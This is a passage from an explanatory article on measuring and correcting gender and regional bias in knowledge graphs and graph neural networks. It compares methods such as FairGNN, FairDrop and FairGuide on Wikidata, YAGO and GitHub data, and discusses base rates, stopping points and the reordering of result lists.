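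The nonlinear test matters because a linear measure can miss a perfect signal. Suppose all men are at 0 on some coordinate, half the women are at −1 and the other half are at 1. The coordinate is uncorrelated with gender, yet its absolute value identifies everyone's gender correctly.

Kraft and Usbeck similarly conclude that existing bias measures for knowledge graphs capture so little that it is hard to judge whether a correction has worked.

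### Corrections for graph neural networks

In a graph neural network, gender can reach Anna's representation through her own gender triple and through neighbors such as her spouse or school. The method in *Mitigating Relational Bias on Knowledge Graphs* (2022) corrects for bias while the network combines information from neighbors, including those several steps away, unlike methods that correct the final vectors just before use. The journal version, *Fair-RGNN* (2025), applies the method to two networks, RGCN and CompGCN, and reports less bias between gender and occupation on benchmark graphs, with predictive performance preserved.

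*Benchmarking Fairness-aware Graph Neural Networks in Knowledge Graphs* (Sasaki, 2025) made a broader comparison. One of its tasks was to predict whether people in Wikidata are politicians, using a graph of 1.1 million people linked mainly by family and other personal relationships. The table gives the results for a standard network type, with training stopped when accuracy was highest. The parity gap is the difference between men's and women's selection rates, and the recall gap is the difference in recall, both in percentage points.

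| Method | How it works | Accuracy | Parity gap | Recall gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | – | 67.1% | 2.0 | 0.8 |
| FairGNN | Trains against a gender predictor | 66.5% | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| FairDrop | Removes links that cause bias | 66.7% | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| NIFTY | Varies attributes and links in training | 67.8% | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Undersampling | Trains on less of the data | 72.2% | 19.5 | 11.6 |
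| FairSIN | Strengthens information unrelated to gender | 73.0% | 21.1 | 13.7 |

FairGNN's near-zero gaps make it seem the fairest method, but it may have them only because it calls almost everyone a politician. Politicians are 66.8% of the people with both labels, so calling everyone a politician would be about as accurate as the first three methods in the table and would produce no gap of either kind.

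Sasaki concludes that the trade-off between accuracy and fairness is clearer in knowledge graphs than in the social networks usually used in such tests. For Wikidata, base rates explain much of this trade-off. In the labeled data, 77% of the men and 21% of the women are politicians, so a perfect model would have a parity gap of 56 points. A model that calls everyone a politician has no parity gap, so improving it towards perfect accuracy has to widen the gap. FairSIN's recall gap of almost 14 points is more worrying, because a perfect model would have no recall gap.

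The results for YAGO, another large knowledge graph, are a better test of correction. The task was to distinguish people in politics, government or academia from those in the arts, and the groups were people from Western and non-Western countries. The two groups' recorded rates differ by only 2 points, but the uncorrected model had a parity gap of 24 points, which the base rates don't explain. FairDrop reduced the gap to 12.5 points, but accuracy fell substantially, from 69.9% to 61.6%.

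When training stopped mattered about as much as which method was used. Across the three knowledge graphs, the stopping point accounted for 47% of the variation in parity gaps and 50% of the variation in recall gaps. Two papers on the same correction could therefore lead to different conclusions just because training stopped at different points.

### Adding links and reordering lists

Filling gaps in a graph with predicted links may do little to correct its imbalances. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Let's Grow an Unbiased Community* on a network of more than 30,000 GitHub developers. The task was to predict which developers were popular, and the parity gap was between those in developed and developing countries. Adding 4% more links with an ordinary link predictor reduced the gap only from 12.5 to 11.9 points, while adding random links reduced it to 11.0.

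Lu and colleagues' method, FairGuide, estimates how each possible link would affect the balance between groups in the network's communities, and adds the links that help most. They prove that making communities less related to group membership limits how strongly later predictions can depend on it. The limit can be loose. If communities have a correlation of 0.8 with the predictions and none with group membership, the predictions could still correlate with group membership at up to 0.6.

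The approach also doesn't transfer easily to knowledge graphs. Suggesting a link between two GitHub users may lead them to follow each other, which would make the link true, but linking a woman to "physicist" doesn't make her a physicist. For facts about professions, a method like FairGuide could at most help editors decide which missing facts to look for first.

Developers can also leave the graph and the vectors unchanged and reorder only the final list. Mattos and colleagues combine their reordering method with separate predictors for different kinds of links. With enough candidates of each gender, reordering the results of a people query can bring women's share close to any target. Reordering does not help with a profession query, where a woman whose score for "banker" was too low because of her gender keeps that score.
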